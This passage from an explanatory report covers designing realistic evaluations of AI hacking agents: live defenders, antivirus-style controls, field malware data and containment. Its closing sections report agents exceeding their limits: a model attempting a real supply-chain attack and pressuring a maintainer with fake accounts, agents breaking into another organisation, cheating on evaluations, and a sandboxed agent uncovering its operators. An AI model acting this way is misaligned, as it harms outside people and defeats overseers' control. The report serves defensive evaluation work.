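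The attacker broke in and took over between 2 and 12 machines in all ten experiments on an enterprise network. In all ten on a military network, the defence held or the two sides reached a stalemate. The network decided the outcome regardless of the defender or the group being imitated. Success rate cannot distinguish between models on a range where the attacker always wins or always loses, although the time to detection may still differ. Twenty experiments also allow only one run for each combination of network, group and defender, which is too few to measure a difference between two groups.

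The military network may have withstood the attack partly because the attacker ran out of time. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which an unopposed attacker needed about 48 cumulative hours to take over a military-grade range completely, compared with 4 hours for an enterprise range. In the new study, the attacker had about five and a half hours. They reply that it had run out of workable approaches and was repeating its scans well before the end. Running the attacker for the same time with no defender would show whether the time limit alone could explain the result.

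Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that live defenders keep a range useful for longer, because better AI models will improve both sides. But if both sides improve, the score can stay the same even as attackers become more capable. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 30% of runs this year, and next year a much better attacker succeeds in 30% of runs against a much better defender. An organisation that still has this year's defences would then be in far more danger. Evaluators therefore also need to test each new attacker against a defender that stays the same.

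### What antivirus testers learned

Antivirus testers have had to solve many of these problems. The simplest test is to scan a folder of malicious files and count the detections, but this misses protection that works only when a program arrives or runs. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives therefore also run whole-product dynamic tests. The tester installs the complete product, with its usual settings, on a normal computer connected to the internet. The tester then exposes the computer to a threat by a realistic route, such as a malicious web address, lets the attack proceed unless the product stops it, and checks whether the attack changed the system.

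Such a test gives a product credit for blocking the web address, flagging the file or stopping the program once it starts to do damage. AV-Comparatives separately counts cases where the product leaves the decision to the user, since a warning protects only those who heed it. The government organisation had the same problem on a larger scale when nobody there read an alert.

Testers also run each sample on an unprotected machine to confirm that it works. Otherwise a product could get credit for stopping a broken program. Evaluators can do the same for an AI agent by giving it the same task on a copy of the network with the defence switched off. If the agent completes 16 of 20 runs without the defence and 6 of 20 with it, the defence probably prevented about ten successes. If it completes 6 of 20 either way, the defence may have contributed nothing.

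Finally, testers run separate false-alarm tests on harmless files, because a product that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. An AI evaluation needs a slightly different control, since EDR software might raise an alert simply because an agent types commands much faster than a person. The evaluator should have the same agent carry out harmless administrative work under the same defence. If this work triggers as many alerts as the attack, the alerts show only that the software detected automation.

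Tests of business security products have also moved towards full attacks. Sophos, a vendor that took part in the 2025 evaluation by MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, describes it as a series of end-to-end attacks on a simulated customer's network with many devices. These tests repeat the same attack against different products. An evaluator of AI models can reuse much of the design by keeping the products the same and changing the attacker.

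### How much AI malware reaches real computers?

Field data can show whether defenders meet AI-written malware in practice. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) covers 405 AI-related malware samples analysed by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. These ranged from programs that only impersonate an AI brand to code written by language models and malware that acts as an agent. Only 12 of the samples had appeared on computers protected by the company's EDR product, Cortex XDR. About 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

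Researchers who upload AI-written programs to VirusTotal to count detections add to the number of AI-written programs in its collection, so estimates of the threat based on that collection may be too high.

McBroom also says that Palo Alto Networks' products detected and blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, and concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. That is no reason to doubt the numbers, but the conclusion is broader than they support.

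The main difficulty is that a sample enters such a set only after someone finds the file, recognises it as malware and connects it with AI. Malware that no product has detected cannot be included, and neither can a program whose author used a language model and left no sign of it. The set may therefore underrepresent the programs that would count against the conclusion. It also mixes malware that impersonates AI brands with code that a model wrote, and a fake AI app written by hand provides no evidence of how stealthy AI-written code is.

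Twelve samples is also a small number. Even if they were selected at random and the product blocked all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). The 12 are distinct samples seen on the computers of one company's customers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attacks. One sample could have reached thousands of machines, while an attacker who generates a new program for each victim would leave many samples that each appear once or never reach a public collection.

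Finding little AI malware in the field can be consistent with high ability in AISI's range tests. Unit 42 looked at programs collected by August 2026, whereas AISI tested agents that can work for hours and build their own tools. AISI also switched off the strongest models' safeguards for its tests.

### Different sites and changing products

A stealth score applies to the defence used in the test, and organisations' defences differ widely. CISA's two attacks used almost the same methods and met opposite responses. Zero Energy is a small network that runs entirely on its owner's premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security. An evaluator can cover some of this variation by testing each agent against several levels of defence, such as automated protection only, a slow response team and a fast one. An average across these levels would hide the information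 that a particular organisation needs.

Products also change, so models tested months apart face different defences. Saving a copy of the product allows fair comparisons between models, but the copy becomes less like the products real attackers face. It may also work poorly if it cannot consult its vendor's servers, as Zhu and colleagues found with some desktop antivirus products. The best compromise is to test every model against the saved copy and also test the newest model against the current product.

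Realistic ranges take a lot of work to build and may not stay difficult for long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the first tests that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Human responders would add to the work. If each run lasted 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, twelve runs would need about 185 hours of monitoring, even with only one person on duty at a time.

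### Keeping realistic tests contained

The most serious drawback of a realistic test is that it can harm people outside it. According to AISI, during a routine cyber evaluation with internet access in July 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In the same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on *ExploitGym* broke into another organisation's systems.

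Neither danger is limited to one model. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and an agent may also search an outside system for an answer.

A whole-product test works best with an internet connection, because many products analyse files on their vendors' servers. But for safety, an agent that is trying to complete an attack should not have one. The evaluator can let the security product contact its vendor through a separate, filtered connection that the agent's machines cannot use. The range should contain copies of any services the agent needs, such as a software library or an email server.

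The network has to enforce these limits, since an instruction to stay inside the range doesn't prevent an agent from leaving it. No password or access key in the range should work elsewhere. The machines that run the agent, store the results and grade them also need to be separate from the ones under attack. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox learned the institute's name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history, despite measures meant to prevent this.

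An evasion test encourages the agent to avoid monitoring, so the defence being tested cannot also be the system that contains the agent. A second monitor, outside the range and beyond the agent's reach, should record all traffic and cut the connection if anything tries to leave. To avoid repeating the government organisation's mistake, the evaluator also needs someone on duty to act on this monitor's alerts.

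Before running the strongest models, evaluators can test the containment. AISI's published benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, safely measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI has also changed its security since the July incident and says more work remains. Many evaluations take place outside the labs that make the models, and OpenAI has said it will give its outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. A tester who cannot implement these controls should use a less realistic range and accept a less informative result.
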